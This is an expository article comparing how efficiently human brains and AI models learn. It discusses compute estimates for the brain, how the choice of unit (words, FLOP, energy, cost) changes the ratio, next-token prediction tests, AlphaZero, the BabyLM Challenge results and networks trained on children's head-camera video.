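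If the original number is meant as effective compute, a gap based on it would describe the methods of 2023 rather than today's. If methods have improved a hundredfold since GPT-4, then 10^27 FLOP today achieves what took 10^29 FLOP in 2023. Better algorithms raise a model's effective compute, so counting this way would make GPT-6 look less efficient as its developers improved its algorithms.

Forethought uses the gap as the first part of its estimate of how much AI software could improve. It adds four to ten orders of magnitude because an ideal learner could have better data than people get and better algorithms than the brain's, which brings the total to about twelve. If the gap is three orders of magnitude instead of five, the total would be about ten.

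### Why Byrnes's figure is lower

Byrnes accepts Carlsmith's method but chooses lower numbers at nearly every step. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he uses 10^14 synapses because the higher count seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from generous rounding. He also prefers one spike every ten seconds and one FLOP per synaptic event. He settles on 10^14 FLOP per second as a "very conservative upper bound", which is about the speed of the Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card. Over a billion seconds, this gives 10^23 FLOP.

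He then argues that a sensible program would need much less computation, maybe a hundredth as much, because it would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes vastly longer. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, and 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s could imitate it well enough to play its games. A programmer who later tried to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer. Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's figure includes similar extra computation for imitating the brain's hardware too closely.

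These examples make it likely that 10^15 FLOP per second is more than the brain's algorithm needs. They don't show how much more, because in each case somebody already understood what the machine was doing. Byrnes says he offers the factor of 100 without justification. If he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

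Byrnes expects training on a single RTX 4090 to take "many months", a claim that depends on the whole discount. At the speed he quotes, the 2 × 10^22 FLOP implied by *Foom & Doom 1* would take the card over seven years. To finish within a year, training could use no more than about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the range that follows from Carlsmith's estimate. Byrnes expects that researchers would instead use something like ten data-center GPUs, which would still be cheap.

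### Cannell's case that little is left to gain

Jacob Cannell also starts with about 10^14 synaptic events a second but reaches a much higher total. In a brain, only the synapses that receive a spike are active at a given moment. A GPU reaches its top speed only when it multiplies whole grids of numbers, including the zeros. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that a GPU would need about 10^16 FLOP per second to do the same work, or 10^25 FLOP over a billion seconds. GPUs also fetch numbers from memory more slowly than they multiply them. Allowing for this, he estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

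He believes no major algorithm is left to discover, partly because neural circuits have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years and similar designs have appeared repeatedly in distantly related animals. He also compares the search for better software to video game development, where programmers got nearly everything possible out of each new console within a few years. If a much better way to learn existed, he would expect evolution or the AI industry to have found signs of it by now.

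The evolutionary argument gives a reason to think that brains are hard to improve on, given what evolution had to build them from. It gives less support to the claim that artificial networks are almost as good. To show that, Cannell needs to compare what the two achieve with similar amounts of computation. In 2023 he offered GPT-4 as an example, calling it "proto-AGI". It took about 10^25 FLOP to train, which was in the middle of his range.

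GPT-6 is a harder test because its training used about ten times the compute at the top of Cannell's range. 3DM credits it with solving five open mathematical problems in a day and completing the games Portal and RimWorld on its own. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it also ranked first on Epoch's combined index of AI abilities. Cannell's range was about right if human-level means expert performance on many difficult tasks. But if it means learning an unfamiliar job as readily as a person does, 10^26 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2025 and 2026. An error of one order of magnitude would be small for an estimate of this kind, but the error grows with each larger run that still falls short.

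### What a ratio of FLOP compares

A ratio of FLOP measures compute efficiency only if both learners reach the same level of performance, and GPT-6 and an adult don't. The model has learned facts from medicine, law, chemistry and hundreds of other fields, while a person spends a lifetime learning one or two of them well. If it took a thousand specialists to match all that knowledge, their lifetimes would add up to 10^27 FLOP, the same as the model's training. This comparison is too generous to the model, because the specialists would all have spent most of their childhoods learning the same things. But it shows how much the thousandfold ratio depends on comparing the model with a single person, who knows far fewer fields.

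The ratio could also understate the brain's advantage. A ratio of 1,000 counts the computation that the model used without reaching the human level, and reaching that level could take far more. Byrnes says the human advantage is the ability of people to figure out tasks they don't yet know how to do. If a larger training run would not give a current model that ability, then no finite ratio describes the gap.

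A frontier run is also a poor guide to how much computation the model's abilities require. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to the later stages of training. Relative to the estimate of 10^24 for a brain's lifetime computation, the gap therefore shrank between the two releases, and it will have grown again with GPT-6. Part of that change reflects how much compute OpenAI chose to use. These figures also exclude the experiments that led to the final run.

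The human total leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain much as experiments shape a model. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP, and adding that would make the human total far larger than the model's. But including all of it would be misleading, because the results of evolution reach a newborn only through the genome. The genome contains about 750 megabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up around two terabytes at 16 bits each. A newborn may inherit an excellent learning algorithm and some useful expectations, but far less information than a trained model contains.

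Older models allow a fairer test because they used about as much computation as a person does in a lifetime, and we know what they could do. PaLM used 2.5 times the central estimate for a human lifetime and could not have done an ordinary office job. If that estimate is right, the methods of 2022 produced much less ability from a lifetime's worth of computation than a brain does. But if the true figure is 10^26, the first model to reach it was Grok 3, which was far more capable than PaLM, so the gap in efficiency would be smaller.

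### Synapses and parameters

Cotra treats synapses and parameters as "broadly analogous" and expects a transformative model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is within the range for the number of synapses in a brain. On this assumption, GPT-3 was about 570 times smaller than a brain with 10^14 synapses, but it used each parameter on 300 billion tokens. A synapse that receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second handles 100 million to a billion spikes in a billion seconds. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives about 5 × 10^22 for GPT-3, and multiplying synapses by spikes gives 10^22 to 10^23 for a person. The totals are about the same, but the brain's is spread over a much larger network, which might help to explain why people need less data.

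Byrnes thinks a synapse stores far less than a parameter does. He thinks at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and guesses that this knowledge would compress into about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold at most about 10^11 bits, or 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 doesn't have enough memory to hold 100 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his forecast.

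There are good reasons why a brain might need so many synapses to store so little. An artificial vision network can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere in a picture, but the visual cortex probably has to learn edges separately for each small part of the visual field. A synapse also stores information and calculates with it in the same place, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Byrnes later added that most of the brain's capacity may go to tracking unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up.

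Cannell puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, or nearly one bit per synapse. After reading a draft of Byrnes's argument, he objected, by Byrnes's account, that people are too capable to store so much less than a language model. He also thought that compressing the brain's memory into so little storage would greatly increase the computation needed to use it.

A synapse might also be worth many parameters. Carlsmith mentions a deep network trained to reproduce the behavior of a single neuron in detail. Using such a network for every neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP per second, or roughly ten million FLOP per second for each synapse. Carlsmith doubts that the brain's abilities depend on so much detail, but nobody has shown how much of it a program could leave out. Until someone does, a claim that the brain is a hundred times larger than a given model depends mostly on how many parameters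 a synapse is assumed to be worth.

Byrnes answered Cannell's second objection by comparing the compute a brain uses for one thought with the compute GPT-3 uses for one token. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and ideas at 10^13 FLOP per second, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses a tenth of that, 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, including learning. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three, and equating a token with a thought is very loose. Still, the comparison gives no sign that a brain gets more out of each operation than a model does once both have learned.

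Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. He cites an estimate from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI could be several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.

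## Why the size of the gap depends on the unit

A leading model trains on about 150,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as the central estimate for a human brain over a lifetime. Yet a child's eyes send the brain about 15 times as much information as a model's training text contains. These figures are compatible because "more efficient" has a definite meaning only once a comparison specifies the resource being counted, the performance both learners must reach, what each has at the start, and the range of tasks they must handle.

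### Four choices behind every ratio

Whether a person learns chess more efficiently than AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, depends on whether you count games or hours. AlphaZero became better than any person after about 20 million games, which took four hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that the Go champion Lee Sedol has played around 50,000 games in his life. A chess professional with a similar record would have needed 1/400 as many games as AlphaZero but thousands of times as many hours.

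The gap also depends on the required level of performance. After a few games of Go, a person can beat someone who has just learned the rules, but becoming a champion takes tens of thousands of games. A ratio between people and machines at one of these levels may not hold at the other.

A different starting state can change the result even when the learning method stays the same. The developers of the Swiss language model Apertus used about 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to pretrain it from random parameters. For a later version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they continued from earlier training and used about 1.1 GWh. Counting only the later run would make training seem almost five times more efficient. Similarly, The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* argues that animals need little data partly because the genome builds circuits that can perform complex tasks with almost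 no experience.

Testing a narrow range of tasks usually favors a specialized program. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee in 2016, learned to play on a standard board. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* expresses doubt that it could adapt to other board sizes as easily as people do. If the test included ten variants of Go, AlphaGo might need extra training for each one, while Lee would need very little.

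### What each unit measures

Measuring the gap in words shows a developer how much text to collect, but it leaves out everything a child learns without language. Measuring it in bits makes it possible to compare sight with text, although the child's total depends on where the bits are counted.

Researchers who train programs to play games or control robots often count environment steps, where one step is an action and the world's response to it. This unit suits cases where each attempt is slow or could break a robot. But the designer chooses how long a step lasts. Two hours of an Atari game come to about 100,000 steps if the program acts on every fourth frame, and about 400,000 if it acts on every frame. The count also leaves out any practice the learner simulates internally.

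Elapsed time measures how soon a learner will be ready, but for a computer it depends on how many chips work in parallel. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That would take about 100 days on 100,000 chips, a seventieth of the 20 years a person needs to grow up, but 28,000 years on one chip.

Counting FLOP helps a developer decide how large a computer to use, but any comparison with a person depends on a guess about what the brain computes. Measuring joules helps a utility decide how much electricity to supply, but the total depends on the efficiency of both the learning method and the hardware. Knowing the price helps a company decide whether a project is worth doing, but prices change. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, so the same run costs about a third less after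 a year even if the model learns in the same way.

The table compares a person with Grok 4. Newer models exist, but *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers have not disclosed the full compute or energy use of several recent ones. The table's figure for text is 40 trillion tokens, the size of the largest open training sets. The figure for the cost of raising and educating a person is an assumption.

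| What is counted | A person | A leading model | Model compared with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 million by age 18 | 30 trillion | 150,000 times |
| Information from sight or text | 300 terabytes by age 12 | 20 terabytes | one fifteenth |
| Calendar time | 20 years | about 100 days | one seventieth |
| Hours of brain or chip time | 175,000 | 246 million | 1,400 times |
| Computation in FLOP | 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |
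| Energy | 3.5 megawatt-hours | 310 gigawatt-hours | 90,000 times |
| Money | $500,000 (assumed) | $490 million | 1,000 times |

The largest ratio is about ten million times the smallest.

### Energy for a brain and a data center

A brain uses about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. To estimate the energy used to train Grok 4, Epoch AI started with the 700 watts an H100 can draw, roughly doubled it to include other equipment, and added 20 percent for cooling and power losses. It then multiplied the result by three quarters, since chips in training rarely run at full power. Over 246 million chip-hours, this gives 310 gigawatt-hours.

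Much of the 90,000-fold gap in energy comes from hardware. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years. Grok 4's training used roughly 800 times as many operations and 110 times as much energy for each one. Only the factor of 800 could reflect a difference in how the two learn. The factor of 110 is far below the factor of 10,000 that Byrnes used for how much more power a computer would need to match the brain.

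A training run with published figures gives a similar result. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 5 GWh for training the larger of its two models, which works out to about 130 times as much energy per operation as a brain uses. The energy figure covers the chip modules but not the cooling.

The Transmitter gives two likely reasons for the brain's low energy use. Neurons in the cortex rarely fire, and firing takes most of their energy. Brains also tolerate errors: up to 90 percent of spikes can fail to release any signaling chemical at a synapse. A digital chip, by contrast, uses a lot of energy to keep every 0 distinct from every 1. A chip that copied both features could use much less electricity and still need just as many examples to learn.

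The ratio also depends on what counts as energy for learning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it also "takes a lot of energy to train a human." *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was counting the food a person eats over 20 years. A whole body uses about 100 watts, so including it raises the person's total to 17.5 MWh and lowers the ratio to about 18,000. Counting each American's share of all US energy use, about 81 MWh per year by Epoch AI's figures, raises the 20-year total to about 1,600 MWh and lowers Grok 4's ratio to about 190.

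But if a person's total includes a share of factories and highways, the model's total should include more than its final training run. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that final runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute at three AI companies. If the same was true of Grok 4, its total would be over 1,200 GWh and the ratio at least 760.

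Once training is over, the comparison can favor the machine. The Transmitter estimates that a conversation with ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power as a whole brain. But an array of chips can serve many people at once, so its power is a poor measure of the energy used per answer. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in under two minutes, so a person who thinks about the question for longer uses more energy than the chatbot.

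### When the target is the next token

People look like much worse learners if the task is predicting the next token, which is what pretraining rewards. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages of web text. Across 18,530 guesses, people were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each scored only 26 to 32 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on a podcast transcript, in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 percent of the time and GPT-2 was right 36 percent.

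The researchers also tested how well people assign probabilities to tokens, as models do in pretraining. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 people compared two at a time, the real one and one that GPT-2 had suggested, and said how likely each was. The researchers used 1,640 of these answers to estimate how much probability people give to the correct token, and people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This test may be unfair to people, because they could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and sometimes misunderstood the scoring. Unfamiliar tokens may also have hurt them in the guessing game, where the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

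These experiments compare performance rather than sample efficiency, because the models were trained on far more text than the players had read. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 1,100 times as many as a person receives by adulthood. Still, no player came close to GPT-3's score, and nobody knows how much a person would need to read to match it, or whether any amount would be enough.

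Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute much of the models' advantage in predicting text to memory. A model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace can predict "Tupelo", while many readers have never learned it or have forgotten. Models can also reproduce exact words from thousands of words earlier, and they sometimes memorize a passage after seeing it a handful of times, far fewer than a person would need. Models are therefore more sample-efficient than people at learning to recite a text.

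But a person can use language well without this ability. As Shlegeris and colleagues point out, a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to consider all of them. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that people seem to do better on the tokens that matter more. Models also seem to be getting better at something people don't do, judging by reading speeds. People slow down at words they don't expect, and until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted these slowdowns better. Oh and Linzen found that the relationship has since reversed, and that models trained on less text now match human readers more closely.

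### One player or the whole profession

AlphaGo learned from at least 100 million games before it faced Lee, 2,000 times as many as he had played. AlphaZero needed about 44 million games to beat Stockfish, then the best chess program. That is 880 times as many as a professional who has played 50,000. Branwen suggests comparing AlphaZero's total with all the games human professionals have ever played. If each professional plays 50,000 games against other professionals, 1,760 of them would play 44 million, since each game has two players. Roughly 2,000 people have become chess grandmasters, so by this count AlphaZero played about as much chess as the whole profession.

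Comparing AlphaZero with the chess profession is reasonable because no grandmaster works out chess alone. A young player studies openings and endgames that earlier players took generations to develop, while AlphaZero had no human games to learn from. But *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) points out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and the method of searching through possible moves, both of which people can learn for themselves.

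But no player studies 44 million games. A coach can explain in an hour what took others decades to discover, and being able to learn from that explanation is part of what makes people efficient. Counting every game in history would hide this advantage. The profession's total is therefore the better comparison for how much play it takes to discover good chess, while one career is better for how much experience a learner needs with good teaching.

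AlphaZero looks efficient by another measure, the number of positions it examines while choosing a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examines 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero's long training let it play better than Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions.

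### Bits of new behavior per experience

Words, games and FLOP measure what a learner uses, not how much it learns. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, proposes dividing the amount of new behavior, in bits, by the number of experiences it took. Suppose an animal has to match each of *m* situations with the right one of *n* actions. There are *n^m* possible sets of matches, so identifying the correct set takes *m* × log2(*n*) bits. An animal that always chooses correctly has learned that many bits. If it still makes mistakes, Meister subtracts the uncertainty remaining in its choices.

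One of his examples is a mouse in a maze with 64 possible end points, only one of which has a reward. The shortest route starts with a choice between two directions, followed by five choices among left, right and back. Learning it takes log2(2) + 5 × log2(3), or 8.9 bits. Mice master the route after about ten rewards, so they learn almost one bit per reward.

Mice learn far more slowly in a common laboratory task, where they turn a wheel left or right depending on which side of a screen shows an image. Learning which of the two actions is correct for each of the two sides amounts to 2 bits. After 10,000 trials, mice choose correctly 85 percent of the time, which by Meister's formula means they have learned 0.78 bits. They learn about 0.00008 bits per trial, 11,000 times slower than in the maze.

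The same species can therefore learn quickly or slowly depending on the task. Meister thinks mice are predisposed to learn routes but have little reason to expect a picture to show which way to turn a wheel. People also learn some tasks slowly. He estimates that a golf professional gains at least 11 bits of precision from five years of hitting 100 balls a day, or about 0.00006 bits per shot. But people can avoid a lot of slow learning by explaining things to each other. One person can explain a card game to another in minutes, while a monkey would take months to learn the rules.

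Meister's measure can be used to compare very different tasks, but the result depends on what counts as an experience. The mouse explores the maze between rewards, and those unrewarded trips probably teach it a lot, but they aren't counted as experiences. The measure also leaves out earlier learning. A child who matches 26 animal names to pictures has learned 4.7 bits per name, but already knew how to see, listen and point. A language model that correctly used 26 invented names after one example of each would score at least as well, even if it had trained on trillions of tokens. The measure is therefore useful for judging how quickly a trained system learns something new, but not how much training it needed beforehand.

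### Matching the unit to the decision

Distinct tokens are a sensible unit for forecasting when developers will run out of text, which doesn't depend on how much visual information a child receives. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* describes a standard rule that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. If developers follow it and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, their need for text will multiply by about 2.2 each year. A training set of 40 trillion tokens would then grow to about 450 trillion in three years.

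The cost of a training run depends on its FLOP, which can be converted into chip-hours and priced at a rental rate. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would cost about $490 million at about $2 per hour. Electricity would make up only $25 million to $62 million of this, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip as energy-efficient as the brain would therefore save at most an eighth of the cost if it were otherwise as expensive, while a learning method that needed a tenth of the operations would save about nine tenths.

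A company that wants to know how quickly a system will adapt to its work can ignore the pretraining total and count the corrections each new task takes. Suppose the task is to assign 50 kinds of invoice to eight accounts, which requires 150 bits by Meister's formula. A clerk who learns it from 75 corrections gains 2 bits from each. A model that needs 600 corrections gains a quarter of a bit from each, so it is one-eighth as efficient at this job. The company should also count staff time, because eight one-minute corrections take less time than a single hour-long one.

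## Models trained on a child's share of data

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by training a network on roughly as much data as a child or young animal gets, then testing what it has learned. If the network learns an ability, the data must contain enough information to learn it, although a child may learn it differently. If the network fails, the cause could be its learning method, its small size, or its lack of touch, movement and conversation.

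### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words, roughly the most a child hears by age 12, and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million, which is what a child hears in the first two to five years (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*).

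The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world by checking whether the model assigns a different statement the higher probability when the context changes. In the entity tracking test, the model is given a description of objects going in and out of boxes and has to identify what a box contains at the end.

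Another group of tests, (Super)GLUE, covers reading skills such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The organizers first tested models on these tasks without extra training, and the models did no better than chance. Entrants therefore train their models further on each task, with up to 10,000 labeled examples under the current rules. No child gets that many practice questions, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model learns from a child's share of data.

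### Grammar

The winner of the first contest, ELC-BERT, scored 85 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on about 15,000 times as much text, scored 84 percent. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in missing tokens from the text on either side. Mueller, Ross and colleagues report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that it scored 86.1 percent, 2.5 points below people. With only 10 million words of training text, it scored 81.2 percent.

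These results show that a network can learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from as many words as a child hears. The trillions of words used to train a large model must mostly serve other purposes. But the early winners went over their text far more often than a child could. Children may replay some experiences in memory, but not hundreds of times. ELC-BERT made over 450 passes through its 100 million words, or over 45 billion words in total, and its Strict-Small version made over 2,000 passes.

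In 2025 the organizers limited entrants to about ten passes over the training data, and the new entries struggled to beat older methods. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the Strict track, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the baselines by 58.3 to 57.3. During its training, words that are hard to predict are hidden more often, so the model gets more practice on them. Some models in the Strict track matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, though none matched people on (Super)GLUE.

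The 2026 results are further from human level than GPT-BERT was in 2024. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the Strict track in early May was 80.75 percent, about 8 points below the human score. In Strict-Small, ten leading models scored between 67 and 73 percent in September (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). The limit on passes through the training data probably explains much of the decline, but the organizers also rewrote the testing software in 2025, so earlier and later scores may not be fully comparable.

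The child uses far more computation than the network, even though the network sees its text ten times. The organizers' 2025 version of GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. This took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual rule. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a child's brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 12 years, over 300,000 times as much. Even if only 1 percent of that went to learning language, it would be over 3,000 times the network's total. The contest roughly matches the amount of text but not the computation, so it does not show what a network could do with a child's text and as much computation as a brain.

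BLiMP may also make the models' grammar look better than it is. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point to the objection that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it. More detailed tests show gaps in that grammar. In "What did the girl eat?", "what" stands for the thing eaten, although it is at the other end of the sentence from "eat". Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models trained on child-oriented text learned this kind of link only partly and often failed to extend it from one type of sentence to another.

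### Knowledge and conversation

Outside grammar, the scores are much closer to guessing. The table compares two 2026 entries with random choice. The first, described by Yang and colleagues, had the highest overall score in Strict-Small on September 8. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed it autonomously. The second, a Strict entry from Meyer's *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), learns during training how to split words into parts.

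| Test | Random choice | Yang and colleagues, 10 million words | Meyer, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
| Questions and dialogue (BLiMP Supplement) | 50 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| Tracking objects | 20 | 29.4 | 22.3 |
| Properties of new concepts (COMPS) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.8 |
| Everyday physical actions (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5 | 40.1 | 40.0 |

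The best EWoK score in 2024 was 58.4 percent. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports 59.5 percent, the highest in the Strict track when it was written and a gain of about one point in two years. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the text may not contain the knowledge needed for the test. People rarely say that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, and a child can learn it without being told. If they are right, a better learning algorithm would not help much without another source of data.

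Poor results on object tracking are harder to excuse, because the text of each question contains the answer. If someone moves a key from a drawer to a box, a model has to rely on the described move rather than the usual association between keys and drawers. Qiushi Engine tried to teach this by pairing passages with shorter restatements and later hiding nearby clues, so that the network had to use earlier text. The final model scored 29.4 percent on object tracking, about one point higher than its predecessor.

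One study compared how well models and children recognize replies that break the usual expectations of a conversation, such as that a speaker will be truthful and relevant. Charpentier and colleagues report that models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but that all the models did worse than children. The models had the most trouble judging whether a reply gave the right amount of information.

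Even when a network learns the same words as a child, it usually learns them in a different order. The contest measures how closely the two orders match. Of the ten leading Strict-Small models that Yang and colleagues list, nine scored zero, meaning no reliable relationship, and one scored below zero. One 2025 entry did well on this measure, so the mismatch is not inevitable. But a high grammar score alone is poor evidence that a network learns language the way a child does.

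### Adding pictures and feedback

A child also sees things and gets replies, so the organizers added tracks with substitutes for both. The image track bears on the earlier question of whether images help a network more when it has read only as much as a child. In 2024 the organizers trained baselines on 100 million words, half of them paired with images. The best of these averaged 65.2 on the text tests, compared with 64.8 for the best text-only baseline and 75.7 for GPT-BERT. None of that year's eight submissions to the image track beat the baselines, and the only entry in 2025 also scored below them.

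This is evidence against a large benefit from images, but it isn't very strong. The images were mostly captioned photographs, which are unlike a child's continuous view of its surroundings. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the image data they supplied, which another network had already processed, may have limited what entrants could do.

The 2025 contest added a track in which a larger model teaches a smaller one. In the winning entry, the student network continues a story and a Llama model grades the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. Training then makes highly graded continuations more likely. Fewer than a million tokens of this training improved storytelling and object tracking. The entry averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the 63.0 of the best model trained on text alone, so feedback seems to help with particular skills but not to replace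 ordinary text. Grades are also a poor substitute for a parent, who can point at things and notice what has confused the child.

### Teaching the easy material first

Children may also learn efficiently because the language they hear is better suited to learning. Adults speak to small children in short, simple sentences, and what children hear becomes more complex as they grow. Curriculum learning imitates this by giving a network easy examples first. It was the most popular approach in each of the first three BabyLM contests, but its results have been mostly disappointing.

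In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, ordering their training text by measures of difficulty such as sentence length, word frequency and grammatical complexity. Most found no consistent improvement. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues estimated that models trained with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than others, after accounting for the other methods each team used. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it doesn't establish that curricula do harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. In 2025, the best results again came from changes to the network's design or its training task.

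Some attempts to group or order training examples have helped, however. One 2025 method improved performance by grouping examples by how strongly they affect the model's predictions. The benefit came from the grouping, not from going from easy to hard. Some teams found that simple-to-complex ordering helped networks with under 200 million parameters. A small model trained with a curriculum was also among the top entries in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a separate contest for Chinese.

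Simple speech addressed to children doesn't seem to be essential either. Bazin and colleagues found that realistic child-oriented text had mixed effects on grammar scores. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's 2024 training text was speech to children, while two thirds came from educational web pages and AI-generated text. The winner of the 2025 language tasks in Strict-Small used no speech to children. However, these results concern transcripts, which leave out parents' gestures and their attention to whatever the child is looking at.

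### Learning through a child's camera

Head-mounted cameras record some of what transcripts leave out. In the SAYCam project, three children wore a camera for one to two hours a week from about 6 to 32 months of age. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) gives the totals as 221, 141 and 137 hours. The study trained networks on this video without labels and tested whether they had learned to distinguish everyday objects. One of the main tests, Labeled-S, uses 58,000 frames from one child's video, sorted into 26 categories.

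Orhan and Lake (2024) later trained larger networks on up to 200 hours of video from one child. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* reports that the best ones performed on average about 70 percent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. General-purpose networks can learn a good deal about objects from a small sample of what a child sees, but they learn more from photographs that people have selected and labeled.

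The best-known study of word learning is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, by Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (*Science*, 2024). They trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, with transcripts of what people said. The network learned to give matching internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to frames and words that did not go together. In the test, it was given a word such as "ball" and had to choose the right frame out of four. It was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67 percent.

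This result shows that a network can link some common words to objects without any built-in knowledge of either. The network did much worse on pictures that looked different from the child's home, and was right only about 35 percent of the time on isolated objects against a white background. A toddler who knows the word "ball" can usually recognize an unfamiliar ball in a picture book. But no child in the recordings took the test, so the study doesn't show how far the network was from their level.

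The network also had much less data than the child. A child who is awake 12 hours a day has about 9,500 waking hours between 6 and 32 months, so the network's 61 hours were less than 1 percent of that time. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, and found that networks could learn words from each of the three children's recordings. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) instead gave a network a built-in tendency to pick out objects before linking them to words. This raised accuracy on a Labeled-S test by 2.6 points over the *Science* model's method, which is a small gain for an ability that many psychologists think babies are born with.

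A newer collection, BabyView, has higher-quality video from 31 children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trains several kinds of vision-language models on 863 hours of it, equal to about 72 days of one toddler's waking life. Long and colleagues, who collected BabyView, found that networks improved with more of the footage but did worse than networks trained on curated data, especially at vision. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) adapts tests designed for young children, which should make comparisons with children easier. Its small model, trained on SAYCam, did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on some tasks.

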